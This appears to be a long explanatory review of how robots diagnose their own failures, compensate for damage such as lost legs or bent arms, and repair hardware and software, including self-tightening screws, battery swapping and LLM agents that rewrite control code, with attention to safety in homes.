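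AHA correctly judged every attempt as a success or failure when tested on failures that FailGen produced in a different simulator. On recordings of a real robot, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o with five worked examples. Duan and colleagues graded the models' explanations by their similarity to a reference text. With another language model as the grader, AHA scored 0.47 on the real failures and GPT-4o scored 0.44.

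When the researchers fed AHA's explanations into three systems that write plans or training rewards for robots, or check their progress, success rates were 21% higher on average than with GPT-4 models. But the explanations mostly describe the failure rather than its cause. For example, one of the seven categories is "the object slipped from the gripper", which could happen because of a worn pad, a heavy cup or a weak grip.

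Newer work has improved the explanations but has not settled whether they identify causes. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, which revises its verdict and explanation over several rounds. Its explanations scored up to twice as high as those of earlier methods, but a language model again did the grading. Specialised training may also fail to carry over to new robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. All five purpose-built failure detectors did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

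Part of the problem is that cameras often do not record the cause. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated an arm dropping objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A simple classifier identified the cause from force and gripper readings 99% of the time. The best image-based classifier was right 55% of the time, where chance is about a third. Six open VLMs, given only images, did no better than always guessing the most common cause. When the researchers added the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than that.

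*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes an assistive robot whose explanations draw on records from its own software. The explanations were correct for all the simulated failures to locate an object and for 79% of errors in the robot's record of the state of the world. A VLM without the software records did considerably worse.

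Even the right measurements may not be enough for a model to diagnose a fault. Dan planted known faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot, then gave four current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1, a set of measurements that pointed to a single cause. The models each named that cause in only 27 to 38 of 94 cases. When they also received the simulator's predicted measurements for every candidate cause, they each got 89 to 94 right. They had lacked a table of fault signatures, the same tool that Banerjee and Chernova wrote by hand.

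### Is a fluent explanation evidence?

In one of Dan's cases, Opus 5.5 used a sensible-sounding argument to rule out a fault that was present. The robot steered too weakly and also lacked a cap that should have slowed it down in turns. Opus 5.5 sent it down a long straight, found that its top speed was within the rated limit, and concluded that the cap was not missing. But another line of code also limited the top speed, so the test would have given the same result with or without the cap.

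An explanation can also be wrong about what produced the model's answer. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) test for this in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They ask a VLM a question about an image, use an image generator to alter the visual details its explanation cites, and ask again. If a model attributes a dropped cup to glare on the handle, for example, its answer should change once the glare is gone. Across 120 examples, the explanations often failed this test. A later version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), used 300 examples, including driving scenes, and found substantial failures in every model tested.

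The wording of a question can also affect the diagnosis. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two robot arms opening a locked door, one turning a key while the other pushed. They asked a VLM, Qwen3-VL 8B, whether a particular hand had acted too late. Depending on the phrasing, its answers separated late attempts from other failures almost perfectly or no better than chance. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers could identify the late hand almost every time, so the model had the information but often did not use it in its answer.

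VLMs are still useful for diagnosis because they can suggest a cause that nobody put on the list, which the robot can then test. But the fluency of an explanation should hardly raise the probability of the cause it names. In the cup example, the weight given to the model's diagnosis should depend on how often its diagnoses of similar failures have been right.

### Searching for conditions that break a policy

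*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) looks for a policy's weaknesses before the robot is deployed. The researchers record the policy succeeding and failing under different conditions, such as other table colours, lighting or objects. A neural network maps each condition to a point in a 512-dimensional space, arranged so that conditions with the same outcome lie close together. A second program learns by trial and error to move through this space towards failures, receiving a reward for each one it finds and a penalty for repeating itself. It infers the outcome at each point from the nearest recorded condition, so the search doesn't require running the robot or risk damaging anything.

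Sagar and colleagues tested RoboMD on pairs of one success and one failure. Averaged over three simulated tasks, it ranked the failure as riskier 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the best vision-language model. For conditions it had never encountered, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four tasks. Retraining a simulated lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised the policy's accuracy from 68% to 93%. Retraining on all known failures took about seven times as much data and raised it to only 85%.

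RoboMD finds the conditions under which a robot fails, but these don't fully explain the failure. It might show that a robot drops cups when the worktop is dark, without showing whether the camera underexposes dark scenes or the training data contained too few of them. It also varies the scene and not the robot, so it would help with a poor policy but would never detect a worn gripper pad.

### What fails in 445 dives

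How readily a household robot should attribute a failure to its hardware depends on how often hardware fails, and there is little public data from years of robot use in homes. The closest long record may be that of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that had operated for about 5,400 hours. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) analysed reports on 445 Sentry dives. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives (43%), but only 24 dives (5%) ended early.

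The researchers classified each failure by its cause, the conditions under which it occurred and its effect. The effect could be an aborted mission, a departure from the expected behaviour or gradual wear that had not yet changed the behaviour. Hardware was the most common cause, ahead of software, environment and human error, but it did not account for a majority of failures. Two language models sorted the reports and agreed on 68% of the classifications, and the researchers settled the rest by hand, so the categories are somewhat rough.

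Household robots probably fail from a similar range of causes, because they also have motors that wear out, software that crashes and owners who give unclear instructions. A diagnosis that considers only the policy would miss many of these causes. Most of Sentry's failures were also intermittent, whereas the Fetch's self-debugging method assumes that faults persist. It would miss a loose cable that works during the test and fails an hour later.

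The proportions carry over much less well. Sentry works under crushing pressure with no people around it, and a trained crew prepares it for each dive and inspects it afterwards. Straying from the planned path counts as a minor deviation on the seabed, but a robot that did so in a hallway could knock somebody over.

### Acting on the wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair. Pathak and Krishna weigh this against the cost of asking a person. In their example, the right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10 and a question costs 3. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is correct, then the expected costs are

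acting: 11 − 10p

asking first: 6 − 1.5p

Asking is the better choice when p is below about 0.59. In the cup example, a poor policy was the most likely cause after the camera check, at 61%, so the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The company would have retrained the policy, and a robot with a worn pad would have kept dropping cups. The rule also works only if p comes from a measured track record, because the VLMs' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

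A wrong repair can itself be dangerous. In the locked-door simulation, when the hand with the key is late, the other hand pushes while the door is still locked. That hand's force sensor can't distinguish this from a push that was too weak, and Bonin and colleagues point out that a repair based on that sensor would make the robot push harder. In a home, this could hurt a child behind the door. Joint readings from both arms would have revealed the real cause.

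Failures with two causes are harder still. Of 386 failed attempts in which both hands made the right movements but the door stayed shut, 119 needed both better timing and a harder push. A strategy that named one cause at a time fixed 211 of the 386 within two tries. A strategy that tried the likelier repair and then applied both fixed 297, as many as a strategy given the true cause. But to make up for the uncertain diagnosis, it pushed harder in 323 attempts, compared with 261.

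A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was complete, either. On 50 of Dan's tasks with two planted faults, Opus 5.5 could read and edit the code, and 49 of its repairs passed every hidden driving test, but only 17 of those removed both faults. The faults left in the other 32 caused no trouble on their own and would show up only if something else went wrong. Similarly, a robot that stops dropping cups after getting a new pad may still have a policy that grips too loosely, which nobody will notice until the new pad begins to wear.

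## Carrying on with a damaged body: walking robots that relearn how to move

A robot on the seabed that correctly diagnoses a broken leg still can't have it replaced, because nobody can reach it. It can only compensate by moving differently. Engineers have studied compensation mostly in walking robots. A broken leg usually ruins the old gait at once, but there are many other ways to walk, and the robot can easily measure whether a new gait works.

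In one experiment, a robot worked out how its body had been damaged and then planned a new gait. In another, published nine years later, a robot skipped the diagnosis and tried out gaits until one worked.

### A robot that models its own body

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its program started without a description of how the robot's limbs were connected. From the tilt measurements, the program had to build a self-model, a simulation of the robot's body that predicts the result of a movement before the robot makes it.

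The program worked as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 different self-models that could explain the recorded tilts.
3. It looks for a movement on which the 15 models disagree most about what the sensors will record.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the models to fit all the results so far.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate model and uses it to plan a gait, which the robot then carries out.

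The third step is like choosing a diagnostic test by its expected information gain. If some models have a short front leg and others a full-length one, the robot learns nothing by waving that leg in the air, but a lot by leaning on it.

The program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, but in only 7 or 8 when the movements were random rather than chosen. The robot then lost the lower part of one leg. The program restarted from its best earlier model and could now change only the lengths of the limbs. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the 9.7 cm stump's length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with around 5 cm for random movements. With a corrected model, the robot planned a new gait and moved forward again.

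One weakness of the method is that the program can't compare its models with the real body. Models that agreed with one another tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was modest (0.43). Before the damage, more than half the runs produced a model with the limbs wrongly connected.

### Trying gaits without a diagnosis

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues argue that self-diagnosis needs expensive sensors and often fails, either because the diagnosis is wrong or because nobody has prepared a plan for the fault. Their six-legged robot, which has 18 motors, never identifies the damage. It uses a depth camera to measure how far it has walked.

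Most of the computation happens before the robot is deployed. A program simulates the undamaged robot and sorts its gaits by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground. It then makes random changes to these gaits and keeps the fastest of each type. Simulating 40 million gaits took a 16-core computer two weeks and produced a map of about 13,000 different gaits and their predicted speeds.

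When the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount, it searches this map:

1. It picks the most promising gait and walks with it for five seconds.
2. It compares the distance covered with the map's prediction.
3. It corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. It repeats this until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait, or until it has tried 20.

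This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for the best option when each test is costly. After one test, the new prediction for any gait x is very nearly

μ(x) = P(x) + k × (measured speed − predicted speed)

P(x) is the speed the map gives for x. The difference in brackets is for the gait the robot has just tested, and k is between 0 and 1 and is larger when x is more similar to that gait. After more than one test, a longer version of the formula combines the differences from all the tests.

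Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.30. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, a gait in which one leg spends a quarter more of its time on the ground than in the tested gait has a k of about 0.75, so a prediction of 0.38 falls to about 0.15. If the tested gait never put a particular leg down, a gait that keeps that leg on the ground all the time has a k of about 0.06, so a prediction of 0.30 falls only to 0.28. One bad test therefore rules out similar gaits, and the robot's next attempt will be quite different.

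To choose that next gait, the program picks the one with the highest value of

μ(x) + 0.05 × σ(x)

where σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction. The second term gives a small advantage to kinds of gait that the robot has not yet tried.

Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments on the physical robot, 40 in each of six conditions. For comparison, they measured a standard hand-designed gait in which three legs move while the other three support the body. The table gives speeds in metres per second, with medians for the adapted gaits.

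| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to adapt to a damaged or missing leg. The slowest runs took a little over two minutes.

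The map of gaits seems to matter more than the Bayesian optimisation used to search it. In simulated tests with a leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials, and picking gaits from the map at random still reached 0.21. Bayesian optimisation without the map reached 0.04, hardly better than the ineffective hand-designed gait.

The map also limits what the robot can recover from. Cully and colleagues tried the method on an eight-joint arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, and broke or misaligned its joints in 14 ways. The arm got its gripper to the bin in every run under 12 of these conditions, but in only 60% and 80% of runs under the other two. In those two cases, the postures that would have worked were not in the map.

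### When is it worth diagnosing the damage?

A self-model is more useful if the robot has several tasks left to do. Once the program has the correct length of a broken leg, it can plan how to turn round, climb a step or sit down, and try each movement in simulation first. It can also report which leg needs replacing. The six-legged robot learns little beyond a fast way to walk forward, so it would have to search again for a different task, possibly with a new map.

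Trial and error does better when the robot's model cannot represent the damage. After the Cornell robot was damaged, its program could only change the limb lengths in its model. It could not have accurately described a leg that was the right length but had lost power, and would probably have settled on wrong lengths that happened to fit the data. The six-legged robot coped with an unpowered leg about as well as with a missing one, because it only had to find a gait that still worked.

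The consequences of a failed trial matter too. Some kinds of damage can make the six-legged robot flip over, and the camera then gives nonsensical distances. Cully and colleagues scored these trials as zero distance, the same as standing still. That is a sensible shortcut for a small robot close to the ground. The same scoring would penalise a humanoid no more for falling over than for standing still, and in each of its eight or so trials it would walk through somebody's home with an untested gait. Designers could penalise falls heavily, but the robot would still have to try a gait to learn whether this particular damage makes it fall.

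### An arm that learns its shape from video

Hod Lipson, who worked on the Cornell robot, now runs a laboratory at Columbia University that has replaced the tilt sensors with a camera. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025) describes a neural network trained to model an arm with four joints. Given the joint angles and a point in space, the network predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it there. Repeating this for many points produces a predicted silhouette of the arm. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between this silhouette and the real one in the camera image.

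The arm moved through its whole range while the camera took 12,000 pictures. Using the self-model built from these pictures, the physical arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. No engineer had to write down the geometry of the arm's joints.

Hu and colleagues imitated damage by fitting the arm with a bent 3D-printed link. The predicted silhouette no longer matched the picture, and a robot could use this mismatch to detect such a fault. After they retrained the network on between 10 and 10,000 new pictures, its predictions matched the arm's new shape. They call this recovery from damage. The self-model regained its accuracy, but the paper doesn't report the bent arm completing a task afterwards.

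The setting was also much easier than a kitchen. The arm was black and blue against a plain background, so software could pick it out by colour, and the camera stood a metre away with the whole arm in view. A household robot would need a mirror or a well-placed camera, and would have to separate its arm from the cupboards behind it. It would also have to collect the new pictures safely. In the experiment, the software registered a collision only when a joint failed to reach its target within a second, and then stopped moving the arm in that direction. An arm that hit a person could therefore keep pushing for as long as a second.

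### Legs that keep going when separated

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a third approach, in which the robot neither diagnoses the damage nor stops to run trials. The machines, built at Northwestern University and described in *PNAS* in March 2026, consist of up to five identical modules bolted together. Each module is two rods joined by a sphere that contains a motor, a battery and a small computer. A single module can roll, turn and jump by itself, so there is no central body whose loss would stop the whole machine.

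For a four-legged machine made of five modules, the researchers first trained separate policies in simulation for the intact body and for bodies with one, two or four limbs missing. They then trained a single policy to imitate all of them. At each step, this policy takes in about the last three seconds of sensor readings and motor commands. The input doesn't include which modules are still attached, but a missing leg changes how the body responds to commands, and the policy has learned from its examples which movements work for each response.

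Yu and colleagues tested three amputations on the physical robot, with cuts in places not used in training. They removed one hind leg, then both hind legs, then everything except one module, and what was left kept moving each time. In simulation, they tested many more cases, including attached modules with dead motors. The new policy nearly always outperformed the original one, and it was just as fast on the undamaged robot.

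Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) describes machines that keep moving "no matter what's thrown at them", a much broader claim than three amputations on hardware can support. The machines can't reattach a lost module, so a person has to bolt it back on.

The evidence for all four robots mixes simulation with physical tests:

| Robot | In simulation | On the physical robot |
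|---|---|---|
| Cornell, four legs | Planning of gaits with the self-model | Test movements, and walking after losing part of a leg |
| Six legs | The map of gaits, tests on slopes, comparisons with other search methods | Recovery from four kinds of leg damage and a makeshift repair |
| Columbia arm | Modelling of an undamaged arm | Modelling of a bent arm, but no task performed with it |
| Northwestern, modular | All training, average distances after damage, dead motors | Movement after three amputations |

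The strongest evidence comes from 160 physical runs of the six-legged robot with damaged legs. None of the four experiments tested whether the robot was still safe to be near.

### A bent arm in the kitchen

Yu and colleagues suggest using their machines in minefields and collapsed buildings, where compensating for damage has hardly any downside. A robot that limps out of a collapsed building is better than one that stays in it, and if it falls on the way, it probably won't land on a person.

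Homes are a harder case. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* quotes Yuhang Hu, who led the work on the arm, imagining a home robot that bends its arm on furniture, then watches itself, adjusts its movements and keeps working without repair. This would be convenient, but the self-model contains only the arm's shape, not its strength. The knock that bent the arm may also have cracked it, and the crack can be invisible to a camera until the arm breaks under the weight of a full saucepan.

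Damage can also change how hard an arm pushes. Many arms drive each joint towards a target and push harder the further they are from it. Suppose an arm pushes with 10 newtons for every centimetre between its hand and the target. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) If the robot is handing someone a cup, and an outdated self-model places its hand three centimetres short of where it is, the arm will press the cup into the person with up to 30 newtons of unintended force, about the weight of a three-kilogram bag of flour.

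A walking robot may also need more room to stop. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the time before it starts to brake and a is how quickly it slows down. A healthy robot that walks at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared will stop in 45 cm. If a damaged leg halves its braking, it needs 70 cm. A method that measures only forward speed would count this robot as fully recovered, although it can now walk into a toddler it would previously have stopped short of. To stop in 45 cm again, it would have to slow down to about 0.77 metres per second.

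Losing a foot makes a four-legged robot less stable. When it stands still, the robot stays up as long as its centre of mass is above the area between its feet. If the four feet form a square and the weight is in the middle, the robot can lean some way in any direction before it tips. Without one foot, the area shrinks to a triangle, and the centre of the old square lies exactly on its edge. The robot can shift its body to compensate, but it will still tip more easily than before if a dog bumps into it or it picks up a heavy bag.

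When a robot compensates well for damage, its owner is less likely to notice the damage. With one leg cut to half its length, the six-legged robot reached 0.24 metres per second, the same speed as the hand-designed gait on the undamaged robot. Someone who judged the robot by its speed would conclude that nothing was wrong, and a failure detector could also miss the damage because the robot is completing its tasks again. Meanwhile, the remaining legs carry extra load and wear out faster, and the robot no longer has a spare leg to help it cope with the next fault.

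### Why cutting the power may not be safe

Engineers distinguish two safe responses to a machine fault. A fail-safe machine stops in a harmless state. In a heavy lorry, for example, springs apply the parking brakes and air pressure releases them, so a leak leaves the lorry standing still. A fail-operational machine keeps working despite the fault, as an airliner does when it loses an engine, because it cannot stop in mid-air.

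Most industrial arms can be fail-safe because brakes lock their joints when the power goes off. A robot on a wide wheeled base, like the Fetch, can lose power to its wheels and stay upright, although it may drop whatever it is carrying. But a humanoid stands only because its motors keep correcting its posture. If someone presses an emergency stop that cuts the power, its joints go slack and it falls. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Buckling knees would probably make the fall slower but harder to predict, and the person who pressed the emergency stop is likely to be standing close by.

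Locking the joints doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a robot that freezes mid-step can tip over. The safe state for a humanoid is sitting, kneeling or lying down, and it needs power and several working joints to get there. To be fail-safe, it must therefore be fail-operational (able to keep working after a fault) for the few seconds it takes to reach one of these positions.

Those few seconds are also when compensation would be most valuable in a home. A robot whose knee has just failed needs to sit down without relying on that knee. It has no time for eight trials, or for 16 test movements and some 300,000 simulations. The Northwestern approach suits this problem best because the policy adjusts while the robot is moving. Its designers trained it to keep going forward, but engineers could use the same method to train a policy to get down to the floor with various joints missing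 or dead. They would have to test it on hardware many times before anyone relied on it, because a failure could drop the robot on someone nearby.

Once the robot is down, it has much less reason to get up and carry on. An airliner that has lost an engine lands at a suitable airport, where mechanics inspect it before it carries passengers again. Similarly, a household robot with a damaged leg or arm could move slowly out of the way, tell the owner what has changed, and refuse to carry hot liquids or use the stairs until someone has fixed the fault and checked the repair. This gives up most of the convenience that Hu describes. But a mechanic can get to a home, unlike the seabed, so a household robot seldom has a good reason to work for weeks on a broken leg.

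## Self-repair in hardware and software: a robot that tightens its own screws

Even when a robot can compensate for a fault, somebody still has to repair it. For a household robot, that usually means a technician's visit or a trip to a workshop. But many faults are small, such as a loose screw or a camera knocked out of position, and a robot with two arms might be able to fix some of them itself.

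### Reaching a screw on its own body

Murooka, Okada and Inaba (2019), in *Self-Repair and Self-Extension by Tightening Screws*, tried this at the University of Tokyo with a PR2, a research robot with two arms on a wheeled base. They gave the robot the computer-aided design (CAD) data for its own body, which includes the exact position of every screw. The vendor Indramat US outlines the steps that follow:

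1. The robot finds the rough position of the loose screw, or a person helps it to.
2. It calculates the exact position from the CAD data.
3. It plans how to bring a tool to the screw and turn it, then carries out the plan.

The second step takes some calculation because a screw on the robot's body moves whenever the robot does. The CAD data give the screw's place within a part, such as the forearm, and the joint angles give the position of that part. Combining them gives

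T(screw) = T(part, θ) × T(CAD)

where each T is a position and orientation, and θ stands for the joint angles. The robot can therefore bring the screw to the tool as well as the tool to the screw, much as people turn their wrist to get at a watch strap. One weakness is that the formula assumes a body that matches the drawing. A loose screw may let the part shift by a few millimetres, which could be enough for the tool to miss.

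The PR2's wrist can rotate without stopping, so the robot can spin a screwdriver if the screw is easy to reach. An Allen key is harder to use because the key soon hits the robot's body or the arm reaches the end of its range. The robot then has to let go, grip the key at another angle and swing again, which Murooka calls a regrasp. The planning software searches a graph of possible grips for a sequence that works. If the arm can swing the key by 60 degrees at a time, one full turn takes six swings and five changes of grip.

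The robot could not tell which screw was loose. As Robotics and Innovation's *researchers teach robot how to repair itself* explains, it could detect only that its pose did not match its digital model, and a bent part or a faulty joint sensor could cause the same mismatch. It also couldn't reach some parts of its body, and Khatri (2019) notes in *This Robot Can Do Its Own Repair And Modification* that it might need another robot to tighten the screws there.

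Robots have become better at using tools since then. In *MOTIO* (2026), a humanoid closes a vise with four half-turns of the handle, letting go and taking a new grip each time. *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a robot that lined up small screws with their holes and drove them in with an electric screwdriver. But both robots worked on objects in front of them, which are much easier to see and reach than the back of a robot's own shoulder.

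### What a repair requires

The PR2 needed to locate the fault, reach it and use a tool. A robot that replaces a part also needs a spare, a body it can take apart and reassemble, and a test that shows whether the repair worked.

Locating a fault is easiest when the robot has an exact standard to compare itself with. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) describes a prototype that wandered through a home-like room until it found a mirror, noticed that a letter was missing from the sign on its body, and wrote the letter in with a marker pen. This fault was on the outside and the robot had a record of the correct word, whereas a worn bearing is inside the robot, which has no such record to check it against.

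Even robots built to repair other machines have trouble reaching some parts. *An overview of self-engineering systems* (Brooks and Roy, 2021) reviewed maintenance robots for ships, aircraft, power lines and wind turbines. Most could move to the damage or inspect it, but very few could repair it. Many could work only on the outside of a machine, because engineers had laid out the inside for human technicians.

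Today's humanoids don't seem to be designed for easy disassembly either. In September 2026, Figure announced that it had been melting down its older Figure 02 robots at a foundry in Finland. According to Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), taking each one apart would have used so much of its technical staff's time that it would have delayed a new model, which suggests that these robots would also be poorly suited to dismantling themselves.

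### Spare links, melting tendons and fresh batteries

Another way to meet these requirements is to design the body around repair. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar is 28 cm long, can stretch to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars form a tetrahedron that can crawl and topple over, and a seventh can serve as a walking stick.

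When a link's battery runs too low, the link pulls in its magnets and drops off. In one experiment, the tetrahedron latched onto a fresh link and shed its "dead" walking stick, which rolled away down a slope. The tetrahedron then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new link and walked on. The whole process took a little over six minutes.

The modules solve the problems of tools and disassembly because magnets replace screws and any spare fits anywhere. But in all the physical experiments, a human operator steered the links from a keyboard, and the tetrahedron needed the slope to pick up its new link. The researchers dropped some structures off a 30 cm ledge to see whether they could reassemble. Several attempts failed, some because links rolled out of reach. A household robot that shed parts on a staircase would create a new hazard for people using the stairs.

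Self-healing materials avoid the need for a spare part. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes an artificial tendon for a legged robot that contains an alloy that melts at 47 °C. The melted alloy can rejoin the broken ends, but oxides on the broken surfaces weaken the joint, so the robot uses its own motor to slosh the liquid metal and break up the oxides. A hard landing broke the tendon of a one-legged prototype. After the tendon healed, the robot did 13 squats without breaking it again.

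The material repairs only one kind of damage in one place. Brooks and Roy point out that such materials have no built-in check that they have healed properly, so a robot would need a separate test, such as a few squats with nobody nearby. The alloy also contains lead and cadmium, which are toxic, so a leak in a kitchen would be a serious problem.

Battery swapping is much closer to everyday use. UBTech's humanoid Walker S2 detects when its charge is low, walks to a station and swaps its battery for a charged one in under three minutes, according to *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* (Price, 2025). Galbot's S1 can also change its own battery, and Boston Dynamics has designed its Atlas to do so.

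*想改造工厂的机器人，先被工厂改造了* (仲, 2026) reports that UBTech's earlier Walker S1 needed an hour of charging after about three hours of heavy work. It was therefore available at most 75% of the time. With a three-minute battery swap instead, the same robot would be available 98% of the time. UBTech spent nine months developing the swap, even though the part to replace, the location of the spare and the way to remove the old part are all known in advance, which is not the case when a bearing wears out.

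Swapping an empty battery is upkeep, because batteries run down in normal use and nothing has broken. Tightening every screw once a month would also be upkeep, but tightening the one that made the arm wobble is a repair. When the PR2 screwed hooks onto itself to carry more bags, that was neither upkeep nor repair, because the hooks gave it a new ability.

| Robot | Problem | How it was located | Spare part | Repair or upkeep |
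|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | Loose screw | Mismatch with the digital model, sometimes with a person's help | None | Repair |
| Truss Links | Link without power | Battery check in the link | Link lying nearby | Repair |
| Legged prototype | Broken tendon | No search needed, since the healing material is at the break | None | Repair |
| Walker S2 | Low battery | Measurement of the charge | Charged battery at the station | Upkeep |

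### Sending for a replacement

Companies that run many robots have the simpler option of taking a faulty one out of service. In May 2026, Figure livestreamed three humanoids sorting packages for more than 24 hours. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that a robot with a hardware or software problem can leave the floor for maintenance while another takes its place. According to chief executive Brett Adcock's description in Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад*, the robot diagnoses itself, walks to the technical area and requests the substitute. The work continues, but the faulty robot still has to be repaired, and one with a broken leg can't walk to the technical area.

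In Tokyo, the company GMO instead sends engineers to the robot. NDTV's *Japan Introduces World's First 'Robot Ambulance' For On-The-Spot Humanoid Repairs* describes a vehicle that carries the engineers, spare parts and a replacement humanoid. They diagnose the fault, repair it and readjust the balance and motion controllers before the robot goes back to work. GMO has only one such vehicle so far.

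A household with a single robot has no fleet to draw on, but people there can do the repair by hand. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses "self-repairing" for a robot that starts a repair and talks a person through it. In the experiment, described further in *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), participants connected ten numbered wires while an animated robot face gave instructions. The correct connections depended on the colour of a sticker, and a lamp provided confirmation. This may be the most practical approach for a worn gripper pad. The robot would diagnose the fault and give instructions, and the owner could switch the robot off before touching the gripper.

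### Restoring, recalibrating and rewriting software

A robot can repair its software without spare parts and without having to reach the faulty component. If it starts dropping cups the day after an update, it can go back to the earlier policy, provided it kept a copy. It should also restore the failure detector that matches that policy.

Recalibration brings sensors back into agreement. After someone bumps the camera, the robot can compare the camera's readings with those of the joint sensors, as in the camera check for dropped cups, and correct the camera for the difference. If the camera always places the gripper two centimetres too far left, the software shifts its readings two centimetres to the right. But if the arm is bent and the camera is fine, the same procedure will adjust the camera to match the bent arm. The two will then agree, but both will be wrong about the cup's position.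 A fixed marker on the charging station would give the robot a reference outside its own body.

The newest approach uses a language model to rewrite the robot's control code. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI coding agent ready-made functions for recognising objects, planning paths and moving the robot. The agent combines these functions into a program, runs it and receives a log of every function call, with images from before and after.

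In one simulated task, a robot found a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to approach it. The log showed that the robot had recognised the radio correctly and that the path planner had failed. The agent worked out that the chosen destination was too close to the table, inside the safety margin for avoiding collisions. It wrote a routine that tried approaching from other angles, and the robot picked up the radio.

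ASPIRE then saves the lesson as a reusable skill, with a description of the failure and when to apply the fix, but only after a separate agent has used the skill to repeat the original task successfully. For failures that persist, the system tries several different programs at once and builds on the best ones, because an agent working on a single program can get stuck patching a bad idea.

The detailed log made the biggest difference. When Lu and colleagues added the log and the chance to test repairs, average success on a set of simulated tabletop tasks rose from 14% to 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. Adding the search over several programs raised it to 72%. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE reached 99% across 80 tasks.

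Lu and colleagues also gave an agent skills from simulation to help it program a real two-armed robot. Its programs lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without the skill, and handled a drawer in 11 of 20, compared with none. In a separate experiment, an agent learned on the real robot while solving a Rubik's Cube. The time per completed turn fell from 17 minutes to 3 over three episodes. A person reset the scene between episodes.

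These are strong results for repairing programs, and the agents will probably keep improving, but homes lack much of what makes the method work in simulation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real robots need reliable success detection, safe resets, safety monitoring and calibration maintenance. ASPIRE tests a skill only when it enters the library, so a skill that worked with a new gripper pad could stay there after the pad has worn smooth.

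### What software can't fix

A system that considers only software can misdiagnose a worn gripper pad as a software problem. *ReSkill* (2026) uses records of a robot's attempts to decide whether a failure requires a different task plan or a better skill, and keeps an update only if a paired evaluation supports it. If a worn pad caused the robot to drop a cup, the system would probably change the skill, perhaps by making the robot grip harder.

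A harder grip might even work for a while. To hold a cup between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

N = W / 2μ

where W is the cup's weight and μ is the friction between pad and cup. Suppose the cup weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) and a new pad has a μ of 0.8. Each finger then needs to press with 1.9 newtons. If wear halves the friction, it needs 3.8 newtons, and if μ falls to 0.1, it needs 15, which could crush a thin plastic cup. The new code compensates for the fault, but the pad goes on wearing.

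The table shows what each remedy would do if a robot started dropping cups for one of three reasons.

| Remedy | Worn pad | Shifted camera | Faulty policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier policy | No help | No help | Removes the fault |
| Recalibrate the camera | No help | Removes the fault if the camera is fixed firmly | No help |
| Rewrite the skill code | May hide the fault | May hide the fault | May work around it |
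| Fit a new pad | Removes the fault | No help | May hide the fault |

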